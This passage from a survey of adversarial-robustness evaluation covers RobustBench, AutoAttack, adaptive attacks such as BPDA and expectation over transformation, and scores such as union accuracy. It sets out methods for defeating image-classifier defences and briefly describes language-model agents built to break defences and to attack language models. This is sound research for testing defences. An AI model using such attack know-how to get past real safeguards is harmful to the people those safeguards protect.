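Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack and admit only networks on which they expect the attack to work. A network must have gradients that are generally nonzero, must always give the same output for the same picture, and must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and they usually need a custom attack. Developers must also describe the method in a public paper and share the trained network with the maintainers, who run the evaluation themselves. The maintainers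 may temporarily list a network without its parameters, marked as unverified.

The k-winners-take-all network satisfied all the rules, but its score was still too high. When the maintainers ran Square from 30 starting points instead of one, the network's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy found so far next to the AutoAttack score.

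In April 2026, the top RobustBench score on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ at 8/255 was 73.71%, from the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. That network was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, and most of the other top entries used tens of millions. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%. On CIFAR-100 at the same budget, the top score was 42.66%, with 75.22% clean accuracy.

### Cost and remaining gaps

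AutoAttack is efficient, but it still requires thousands of passes through the network for each picture that survives, so researchers take shortcuts. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, tests a quarter of the CIFAR test pictures and runs 40 steps instead of 100. The paper acknowledges that some borderline pictures escape the attack as a result. With 2,500 pictures and an accuracy near 70%, sampling error alone is about 0.9 points, which is more than the 0.61-point gap between the top two networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The shortcuts do less harm when every network faces the same pictures and settings, as in that paper, but the scores should not be compared with those from a full run.

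Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack does not measure how far its result is from the worst case and that users cannot adjust how much computation it uses. They use attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each picture. One run gives accuracy at every perturbation budget, because a picture counts as robust to any change smaller than the smallest one found for it. They pooled seven such attacks and built a frontier from the smallest change any of them found for each picture. An attack scores 100% if its whole accuracy curve matches the frontier.

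A simple procedure then built sets of attacks by repeatedly adding the queries that raised this score most per query, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Under ℓ∞, the 12,000-query set used 8,700 of its queries for random restarts. Among 13 networks not used in the selection, the largest set matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞.

The improvement depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack already scored between 98.3% and 99.7%, so there was little to gain. Under ℓ2, it fell as low as 93.7% on one ImageNet network, where the new set reached 98.4%. The frontier is only the best result from one pool of attacks, so an attack can score near 100% and still be far from the true worst case. The AutoAttack curves are approximate because Scionis and colleagues measured ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines.

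The same experiments show how much rankings depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues changed the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 from the usual 0.5, 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places in the ranking.

For networks trained with ordinary adversarial training, later attacks have barely changed AutoAttack's results. A 2024 attack called MALT lowered the leading CIFAR-100 network's score from 42.67% to 42.66%. The gaps are larger for networks with unusual components. A version of that network with an added sparsifying operation fell from 44.78% to 42.25% under an attack that accounted for the operation. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a network with a built-in differential equation solver scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy dropped to 64.20% when evaluators added adversarial examples made against the ordinary network it was built on.

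## Adapting the attack to the defence

A network can withstand AutoAttack, the fixed series of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard, and still fall to another adversary with exactly the same perturbation set. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) states this as an informal theorem: for any attack an evaluator proposes, somebody can build a defence that stops it and still isn't robust. For example, PGD can be stopped by rounding an undefended network's final scores to an extremely fine grid. The rounding hardly ever changes the answer, but a tiny change to a pixel no longer moves the rounded scores, so every gradient is zero and PGD can't make progress. An attacker who has read the code can delete the rounding step and attack the underlying network.

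*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using full knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model. It compares a final adaptive attack to a final run on test data. If the developers change the defence afterwards, they need a new attack that takes the change into account.

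### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues re-examined all nine methods accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose developers argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They kept each team's chosen perturbation set and ran between 100 and 10,000 attack steps per image. Seven of the nine methods appeared robust because of what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. They could not lower the results for the other two, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it.

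Obfuscated gradients are a kind of gradient masking in which the design of the defence makes the gradients useless, whatever the network learns. The MNIST network with threshold filters instead learned to mask its gradients during training. A defence can obfuscate gradients in three ways, and each has its own remedy.

Gradients shatter when some step of the defence has no derivative, or when rounding errors make the derivative wrong. A typical case is a pre-processor $g$ that cleans the picture before the classifier $f$ sees it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG file. The cleaned picture looks much like the original, so $g(x)\approx x$. The answer is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the whole defence as it stands to get its output, but pretends when computing the gradient that $g$ did nothing:

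$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

The attacker cleans the current picture $\hat x$, finds the direction that would most mislead the classifier at the cleaned version, and moves the uncleaned picture in that direction. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps than usual. The same method works on any layer without a useful gradient, if a smooth function approximates that layer. The attacker substitutes the smooth function only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the output, the attack failed completely on one defence and was many times less effective on another.

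Stochastic gradients come from defences that use random numbers. One ImageNet defence resized each picture by a random amount and padded it at random before classifying it. A gradient for one random draw says little about the next draw. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many draws $t$ from the distribution $T$ of transformations, a technique called expectation over transformation:

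$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x))=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x)).$$

The developers of the resizing defence had tried attacks on a few fixed patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack on the full range of patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the picture ten times out of ten.

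A defence that feeds its own output back in many times amounts to an extremely deep network, so gradients computed through it vanish or explode and are useless to an attacker. Suppose a defence $g$ uses such a loop to replace each picture with the nearest one that a generator network $h$ can produce. The attacker can get around the loop by reparameterisation, searching over the generator's inputs $z$ instead of over pixels. The loop leaves every generated picture unchanged, so $g(h(z))=h(z)$, and the attacker can leave out the loop and attack $f(h(z))$, where $f$ is the classifier.

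The defence that Athalye and colleagues only partly broke was of this sort. They found adversarial digits among the generator's pictures. A perfect version of the defence would have left those digits unchanged and failed, but the real version's imprecise projection altered them. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of the digits, and the rest were protected by this imprecision, which was an accident of the implementation.

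### Thermometer encoding, from 80% to 30%

Thermometer encoding was one of the seven. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, like the marks that mercury has and has not passed on a thermometer. With ten levels, the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The aim was to prevent the linear build-up of small changes across the picture that Goodfellow and colleagues had described. Gradients cannot be taken through the encoding, so its developers devised an attack that worked on the codes directly. Against this attack on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255), a network with the encoding kept 50% accuracy, or 80% when it was also trained on the attack.

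Their own results gave reason to doubt the 80%. Adversarial examples made on a different network, one with ordinary adversarial training, cut it to 67%, although a direct attack should be stronger.

Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA, replacing the $k$-th mark in the backward pass. The mark jumps from 0 to 1 as the pixel value $x$ passes $k/10$, while its replacement, $\max(x-k/10,\,0)$, rises gradually. For $x=0.66$ the row becomes 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros, and the gradient now shows which way to push the pixel. The accuracy of the network without adversarial training fell to 1% at half the budget and to 0% at the full budget. The adversarially trained network fell from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% they measured for adversarial training without the encoding. It had been trained against a weak attack, so its training did not include the examples that a strong attack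 finds. An evaluator who saw only the 80% would have ranked it far above the adversarially trained network without the encoding.

Another of the seven, PixelDefend, is an early example of purification, in which a generative model is used to remove the adversarial change before classification. PixelDefend moves each picture towards a more probable one nearby. Its developers reported 46% accuracy and thought an attack on the whole system impractical because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. BPDA avoided both problems and reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra robustness. Later purifiers use diffusion models, which restore a picture in many small, partly random steps. The gradients used to attack them must account for both the very deep computation and the randomness, or the purifier will look more robust than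 it is.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of obfuscated gradients, all of which reappear among the sanity checks in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They warned that the signs might not cover every case, but developers of randomised defences began to treat the absence of all five as proof that their gradients were sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that some defences obfuscate their gradients without showing these signs, so a defence can pass the fixed checklist by accident.

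### Thirteen defences with weak adaptive tests

According to Tramèr and colleagues, hardly any developers tested their defences adaptively in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether these tests were any good, Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from ICLR and two other major conferences, choosing only one when two used the same idea, and published the results for all thirteen. Twelve of the defences were for image classifiers and one was for speech recognition. Ten of the thirteen had adaptive tests.

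"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (Tramèr et al., 2020) got around all thirteen defences it examined, using only techniques that were already known. The developers of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results. One recurring mistake in the original evaluations was to apply an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence to the new one without changing it.

Tramèr and colleagues' attack on the k-winners-take-all defence is an example of their method. The defence keeps only the largest values in each layer, in this case the top tenth. Its developers designed it to destroy the gradients, and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for an adversarially trained network.

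Tramèr and colleagues started with ordinary PGD, running 400 steps where the developers had run 40. The loss jumped about, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the loss along a random direction near a clean picture. It stayed flat, jumped to a new level when the picture changed by a tiny fraction of 1%, and stayed flat again. Because a gradient describes only the flat piece on which it is taken, they concluded that the attacker should measure the slope over a wider area. At each step they estimated the average slope around the current picture from 20,000 random perturbations, each paired with its opposite, with a typical size of 8/255 per pixel value. After 100 such steps, accuracy was 0.16%.

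The attack needs about two million evaluations of the network per picture, but requiring that much computation does not count as a defence. With ordinary adversarial training, the same architecture keeps over 40% accuracy under attack, so using the new layer instead gave up nearly all the robustness that training would have provided.

The other cases involved more ordinary errors. All the results below are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255, except those for the diverse ensemble, which use a budget of 0.01.

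| Defence | Developers' test | Re-evaluation | Fault in the developers' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 50.0% | 0.16% | Followed gradients that held only for minute changes |
| Error-correcting codes across many networks | 57% | under 5% | Unstable arithmetic spoiled the gradients |
| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% | Ten steps, and too small |
| Mixup inference, which blends the input with other pictures | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished perturbations, not gradients |
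| ME-Net, which drops pixels at random and rebuilds them, adversarially trained | 50% | 32% | Did not average over the randomness |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | 30% | 11% | Pursued a goal that did not match success |

Breaking the diverse ensemble required no special insight. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original as the Boundary Attack does, reduced it to 0%. Mixup inference added almost nothing, since the underlying network kept 42.5% accuracy under attack without it.

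Tramèr and colleagues thought at first that the detector defence would survive. A base classifier names a class, and that class's own detector then accepts the picture or rejects it as suspicious. The developers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector was already highest. If the classifier outputs "cat", however, only the cat detector matters, and any part of the allowed change used to raise the dog detector's score is wasted. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a wrong class in advance, pushed the classifier to that class, raised that class's detector score, and repeated this for each of the nine wrong classes. With the detectors set to reject 5% of clean pictures, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. They call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a more successful attack, and even a perfect optimiser can fail with an inconsistent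 loss.

Evaluations of detectors also often overlook that standard attacks tend to produce pictures that the network labels with unusual confidence or that lie right on the border between two classes. A detector can learn to spot either kind. One of the thirteen defences checked how much the network's scores changed under random noise, and its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary picture from another class and altered the input until its scores matched that picture's scores. The detector caught at most 17% of the altered pictures. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none, although it still flagged some clean pictures by mistake.

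AutoAttack's developers had tested four of the same thirteen defences. In two cases, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while the tailored attacks broke the defence entirely. AutoAttack also cannot run on defences that may reject an input.

### Beating the standard attack

Since AutoAttack became the standard test, developers have proposed defences that do well against it in particular, whether or not anyone intended that.

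In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) add a step to a network after adversarial training. They compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel's activations over the training images. The step replaces any activation within $\alpha\sigma$ of the mean with $\mu$ and leaves the rest unchanged. They reason that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class but can be exploited by an attacker. The step raised the AutoAttack accuracy of the best network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from 73.71% to 75.28%.

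Inside the band the output is constant, so the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues give this as their reason for adding the step only after training, since a network could not learn through it. The zero gradient also hinders attackers who rely on gradients. RobustBench records a further test in which Auto-PGD used BPDA to get past the step, and accuracy fell to 73.10%, 0.61 points below the network without MeanSparse. For a second network, the step appeared to raise accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but BPDA brought it down to 68.94%. Both apparent gains were therefore artifacts of the earlier test. The networks remain among the most robust on RobustBench because they were adversarially trained.

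Adding dummy classes to a network defeats AutoAttack without disturbing any gradient. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined networks with twice as many outputs as classes. Each real class $y$ out of $K$ has a dummy class, $y+K$. Training teaches the network to assign clean images to the real class and adversarial examples to its dummy. When the network predicts a dummy class, the defence converts it to the real one, so "dummy cat" counts as "cat".

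A standard attack tries to make some other score exceed that of the correct class:

$$z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i<0.$$

The easiest way to do this is to raise $z_{y+K}$, which is exactly what the network has learned to do under attack, and it harms nobody. The attacker should be trying to get past both safe answers:

$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})-\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}}z_i<0.$$

Yu and colleagues built a loss that lowers both scores at once and gives more weight to the higher one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defence that was strongest under AutoAttack fell from 58.61% accuracy under that attack to 32.01% after 100 steps of the new one, and to 29.52% after 1,000. The new attack did better than AutoAttack after three steps, while AutoAttack uses about 4,900. The other two defences fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%. On CIFAR-100, the strongest defence fell from 25.20% to 10.55%.

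Tramèr and colleagues report robust accuracy of over 40% for ordinary adversarial training on the same architecture as these networks. The defence that led under AutoAttack is therefore probably less robust than the plain method it was meant to improve, though its clean accuracy is high, at 88.81%. More steps or restarts would not have revealed this, because AutoAttack was optimising the wrong objective.

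### Automated attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people must design adaptive attacks by hand and that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively. Five years later, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which Tramèr co-wrote, measured how much of this work language models could do. It collected 75 defences of image classifiers, 51 from real research code and 24 from a self-study course in which known defences had been rewritten to be easy to analyse. A language model agent that could write and run code received each defence's code, a working way to run it, a budget and 1,000 images, and had to return altered images. The defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered images fell below half its accuracy on unaltered images.

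The agent followed the steps a person would take to get the defence running, make it differentiable, check with a single FGSM step that the gradient was useful, and extend this to PGD. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Of the 51 real defences, the newer model got 31 running, made 22 differentiable, took a useful single step on 13 and broke 11.

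Much of the difficulty came from old and messy software. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. But when a defence obfuscated its gradients in a way that still allowed PGD to run, the agents never worked out how to correct for it, which is the skill an adaptive attack requires.

Results improved within months. In the July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and the best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. Language models have advanced a great deal since, so agents can probably do better now. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised stronger attacks on language models than more than 30 published methods had, and proposes such a search as the minimum test for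 any defence.

The argument against automation is that a defence can be fitted to any given attack. This doesn't really apply to agents like these, which read each defence and write a new attack. Their failures are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many of the 51 defences a perfect attacker could break by the benchmark's definition. Some may really keep more than half of their clean accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues, which keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, would count as unbroken. MeanSparse would also count as unbroken, because BPDA removed its whole claimed gain but left its accuracy far above half.

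### Skill, effort and comparability

An adaptive attack still gives only an upper bound on accuracy, so when one fails, the defence may be sound or the attacker may have missed something. Tramèr and colleagues could not push the detector defence's accuracy below 11%. They argued that this was close to the true figure because both the defence and their attack were simple, and because doubling the steps and adding restarts reduced accuracy by only another point. They conceded that their evidence would always be empirical.

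Computing time also limits how thoroughly attacks can be adapted. One version of ME-Net needs about a second of processor time to prepare each picture, so Tramèr and colleagues tried only the attack that had worked best on a faster version. It cut the slower version's accuracy to 13%. They did not test the slower version with adversarial training, because training it would have taken about ten years of processor time. They stopped early with mixup inference for a similar reason. Slow defences thus tend to be tested less thoroughly, although, as Athalye and colleagues point out, making attacks take ten times as long doesn't make a defence more robust.

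An outsider also needs working code. When Athalye and colleagues wrote, complete code was public for only four of the nine ICLR methods, and they had to rebuild defences themselves. All thirteen teams in the 2020 study had released their code or supplied it on request. But released code often stops working over time. Carlini and colleagues started from 211 sufficiently different defence papers with public code and, allowing a few hours for each, got the code for 46 to run. The published robustness figures for the rest will probably go unchallenged, whether or not they are correct.

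Adaptive scores are also hard to compare. Attacks differ in their loss, number of steps and author, so a defence that scores 45% under a strong attack may be more robust than one that scores 55% under a weak attack. RobustBench therefore ranks networks by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. The network with a built-in differential equation solver would rank fifth by its AutoAttack score, but it ranks sixteenth because of the later test. Networks that nobody has attacked individually keep their AutoAttack score, which favours defences that attract little attention. The leaderboard lists the 0.16% for k-winners-take-all only in a note, because Tramèr and colleagues attacked a different network.

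Few kinds of defence have performed well under adaptive testing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names two: adversarial training and methods with mathematical guarantees. The guarantees typically take a lot of computation and cover only changes too small for a person to notice.

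## Training on one attack and testing on the others

Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have held up under adaptive attack, but a good result normally applies only to the perturbation set used in training. To measure how much of the protection carries over to other attacks, evaluators train a separate network on each attack in a list and test every network on every attack. The results form a grid with a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack.

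### Reading a grid

Tramèr and Boneh ran an experiment on MNIST and reported the results in a small grid. The attack budgets were 0.3 under ℓ∞, 10 under ℓ1 and 2 under ℓ2. Each cell gives the percentage of 1,000 test digits that a model classified correctly under every attack they ran in one norm.

| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
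| ℓ∞ | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| ℓ1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 |
| ℓ2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

The training and test attacks match on the diagonal, which runs from 91.1 to 71.8, so these cells show what adversarial training achieves when the developer knows the attack in advance. The off-diagonal cells measure how well robustness transfers to other attacks.

The grid is safest to read down a column, where every network faced the same attack at the same budget. Along a row the attack changes, so a low figure may mean only that the attack had a large budget. In the ℓ1 column, ℓ∞ training gave no protection, while ℓ2 training gave most of the protection that ℓ1 training did. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other, since the ℓ2-trained network comes within 11 points of the ℓ1-trained network on ℓ1 attacks, but the ℓ1-trained network trails by 21 points on ℓ2 attacks.

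The grid should include a column for clean accuracy because a picture the network misclassifies without an attack also counts as a failure in every attack column. If stronger training lowers clean accuracy by ten points, accuracy tends to fall across the whole row, even if the network resists changes to the remaining pictures as well as before.

Off-diagonal cells also need stronger attacks than a quick test provides, because gradient masking can inflate them, as it did for the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network under PGD. But a grid for $n$ attacks takes $n$ training runs and $n^2$ tests, which tempts evaluators to use fewer attack steps. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image networks on 100 ImageNet classes with 10 steps of PGD and again with 200, keeping the size of the allowed change fixed. One network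 kept 60.1% of its correct answers after 10 steps and 8.4% after 200, while another lost only two points. Between the two tests, 17 of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points.

The score after 10 steps did not predict which networks would collapse (its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006). A better predictor was how much further 10 steps pushed each picture towards a wrong label than a single step did, relative to the shift the gradient predicted (rank correlation 0.81). The deep test took 41 hours of processor time and the shallow one about two, so a quick way to choose which cells to retest is useful.

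### Thirty-two attacks on photographs

Kang and colleagues built a much larger grid from photographs, training a separate ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes against each of their 32 calibrated ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, JPEG and elastic attacks. They then tested every network on all 32 attacks, which gives 1,024 cells. They trained only on altered pictures, drawing the budget at random between zero and the maximum for that network's attack. They ran 10 attack steps per picture in training, or 30 for elastic warping, and several times as many in testing.

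Every attack targeted one wrong class, picked at random from the 99 available. Untargeted attacks, which can succeed with any wrong class, are easier, so all the networks' accuracies are somewhat higher than they would be against such attacks. Comparisons within a column are less affected, because every network in it had the same advantage.

Training on elastic distortions of four pixels or more generally raised accuracy against distortions of that size but lowered it against every other type of attack. A mismatch between budgets cannot explain the drop, since accuracy against the other attacks fell at every budget tested. Kang and colleagues point out that training at only one elastic budget would have hidden the effect, which appears only as the training budget grows.

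Kang and colleagues also paired five networks trained on ℓ2 budgets from 300 to 4,800 with five trained on ℓ∞ budgets from 1 to 16. The ℓ2-trained networks did slightly worse on ℓ∞ attacks and better on all the others. The five pairs cover every budget at which ℓ∞ training helped, so this advantage does not depend on how the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets are matched. Against each attack in the stronger half of the 32, the network trained on the largest ℓ2 budget did at least as well as whichever ℓ∞-trained network did best.

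The geometry of the two sets may explain this. Each image has 150,528 values, so an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 1 can make a change with an ℓ2 length of at most about 388. The paired ℓ2 budget of 300 is roughly three quarters of that, and the other four pairs have the same proportion. An ℓ2 attacker can therefore come close to the ℓ∞ attacker's spread-out changes, and can also concentrate the change on a few pixels. The advantage of ℓ2 training may not carry over to other datasets. On MNIST, the ℓ2-trained network kept only 0.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack.

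### Too much hardening, and rotations

More training against one attack can also undo some of the protection it gave against another. In an example from later work by Kang and colleagues, which OpenAI published in 2019, raising the ℓ∞ training budget at first made networks more accurate against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack peaked at a training budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and then stayed about the same, while accuracy against the ℓ1 attack declined as the budget grew further, so testing only against ℓ∞ would have missed the decline. Kang and colleagues explain the peak by saying that a budget of 8 was enough to defend against that ℓ∞ attack and that further hardening reduced clean accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy may also explain some of the ℓ1 decline.

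Early tests with rotations indicated that ℓ∞ training gives little protection against perturbations outside the ℓ∞ set. In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained against ℓ∞ noise still failed on small rotations and translations, and that in some cases the training made them more vulnerable. Tramèr and Boneh repeated the test on CIFAR-10, trying every combination on a grid of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to three pixels. An ordinary network had 5.9% accuracy under this attack and an ℓ∞-trained one had about 9%, a negligible improvement. A network trained on rotations and translations had about 83% accuracy against them but 0.0% against ℓ∞ noise.

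The grid in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* covers more attacks with less training. It shows how three more epochs of training on a single attack changed the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network, already robust to ℓ∞ changes, against the other attacks. The attacks were the three ℓp types, a perceptual attack and 17 visible distortions such as snow, fog, blur and a kaleidoscope effect. Training on an ℓp attack improved accuracy against most of the visible distortions, but training on most of the distortions tended to lower ℓp accuracy. The changes across the whole grid added up to slightly less than zero.

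This asymmetry partly reflects the starting point. The network began with ℓ∞ robustness, so it had more of that to lose, and three epochs of training on snow can erase what took many epochs to learn. Kang and colleagues trained for 90 epochs on each attack, which is a cleaner test of what a network learns from that attack. The shorter training is more relevant to the practical case of training an already robust network against one more attack.

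### Average and union accuracy

Nobody can rank networks by a grid of 1,024 numbers, so evaluators reduce each row to a single score. For perturbation sets $S_1,\dots,S_n$, let $\mathrm{acc}(S_i)$ be the network's accuracy when the adversary may use any change in $S_i$. The two simplest scores are

$$\text{average accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{acc}(S_i),\qquad \text{union accuracy}=\mathrm{acc}(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_n).$$

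Union accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every attack in the list. It measures robustness to an adversary who can pick the most damaging attack for each image. It can never exceed the lowest accuracy in the row, which can never exceed the row's average.

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained one network on ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 and another on ℓ1 changes of up to 2000/255, about 7.8 on the 0-to-1 scale. These are the results in per cent:

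| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 43.7 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 59.8 | 53.1 |

Many papers and the best-known leaderboard compare networks by ℓ∞ accuracy alone. On that measure the ℓ∞-trained network leads by almost 18 points, but it trails by almost 37 points on union accuracy. The two networks have nearly the same clean accuracy, so ordinary use would not reveal the difference.

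For the ℓ∞-trained network, the union accuracy equals the accuracy in the ℓ1 cell, so every picture that survived the ℓ1 attacks also survived the ℓ∞ attack. On MNIST, however, the ℓ∞-trained network has a union accuracy of 6.8%, below the 11.3% in its lowest cell, because the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks fooled partly different digits. The cells alone are therefore not enough to calculate the union accuracy.

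The two scores can also rank networks differently. On MNIST, the average puts the ℓ2-trained network first with 46.7%, followed by the ℓ1-trained one with 43.0% and the ℓ∞-trained one with 38.2%. The union puts the ℓ∞-trained network first with 6.8%, followed by the ℓ2-trained one with 0.4% and the ℓ1-trained one with 0.0%. The average doesn't show that all three are useless against an adversary that can choose any of the attacks.

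Average accuracy over a list of attacks is the accuracy against an adversary who picks from the list at random, so it depends on how many attacks of each kind the evaluator includes. If the CIFAR-10 list had contained three ℓ∞ attacks that gave the same result and one ℓ1 attack, the ℓ∞-trained network would have averaged 57.4% and the ℓ1-trained one 56.6%, reversing their ranking. Adding duplicate attacks does not change accuracy against the union of the attacks.

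*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* makes the weights explicit. On CIFAR-10, each ℓp attack counts six times as much as each of the 18 others. On photographs of house numbers, the extra weight goes to snow, blur and fog, to imitate driving conditions. Explicit weighting is defensible where attacks or accidents occur in roughly known proportions. Tramèr and Boneh regard the union as the more natural measure for security, where the adversary chooses the attack.

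### Scores relative to a specialist

Raw accuracies treat an easy attack and a nearly unbeatable one alike. A network that keeps 30% against an attack may be weak, or it may be as good as anything available. Kang and colleagues therefore compare a network with specialists, meaning networks trained on the attack in question. Their score, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), adds up a network's accuracy against attack $A$ over several budgets and divides by the specialists' total:

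$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_k \mathrm{acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_k \mathrm{acc}^*(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}^*$ is the accuracy against $A$ of a network adversarially trained against $A$. A score near 100 means that a network not trained against $A$ does about as well against it as one that was. Kang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks generally scored well below 100 on types of attack they had not been trained against.

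Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, use a similar idea for a whole list of attacks. They count each type of attack at each budget as a separate attack $P$ and define the competitiveness ratio in an average and a worst-case form:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\times\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}\right],\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_P\frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

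Tramèr and Boneh trained one CIFAR-10 network on ℓ∞ attacks and another on ℓ1 attacks. Each network can be scored on an attack by its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of the network trained on that attack. The ℓ∞-trained network scores 100 on ℓ∞ and 24.8 on ℓ1, for an average of 62.4 and a worst case of 24.8. The ℓ1-trained network scores 75.2 on ℓ∞ and 100 on ℓ1, for an average of 87.6 and a worst case of 75.2.

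UAR divides the network's total accuracy across budgets by the specialist's total, while the average competitiveness ratio divides at each budget and then averages the results. Suppose a specialist has 80% accuracy at a small budget and 10% at a large one, and the network under test has 40% and 10%. Its UAR is 50/90, or about 56 on a scale of 100. Its average competitiveness ratio is the mean of 50 and 100, which is 75. The competitiveness ratio weights all budgets equally, even one at which every network does badly, so a network that does as badly as the specialist still scores 100 at that budget.

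Both scores depend on how well the specialists perform. Dai and colleagues averaged the results of three ResNet-18 networks for each attack, choosing this small architecture to save computation. A larger network can beat these specialists, so scores can exceed 100.

### MultiRobustBench

Dai and colleagues applied these scores to 16 published CIFAR-10 networks. They used nine types of attack: ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, two kinds of JPEG noise, elastic warping, small shifts of individual pixels, colour changes, and changes within a learned perceptual distance. They ran each type at 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks and 2,880 tests.

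The best average score was 67.76, from a network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks with additional data. A network trained only on ℓ2 attacks, with the help of a million synthetic images, came second with 65.44. That is a good score for training on a single norm, and it is consistent with the ImageNet grid of Kang and colleagues.

The best worst-case score was 3.30. No specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, so the network with that score was at most 3.3% accurate against at least one of the 180 attacks. Guessing among the ten classes gives 10% accuracy, and a program that always answered "cat" would have a worst-case score of at least 10, the highest on the leaderboard. The score also understates how vulnerable the network is, because the adversary must use one attack for all pictures, whereas union accuracy lets it choose a different attack for each.

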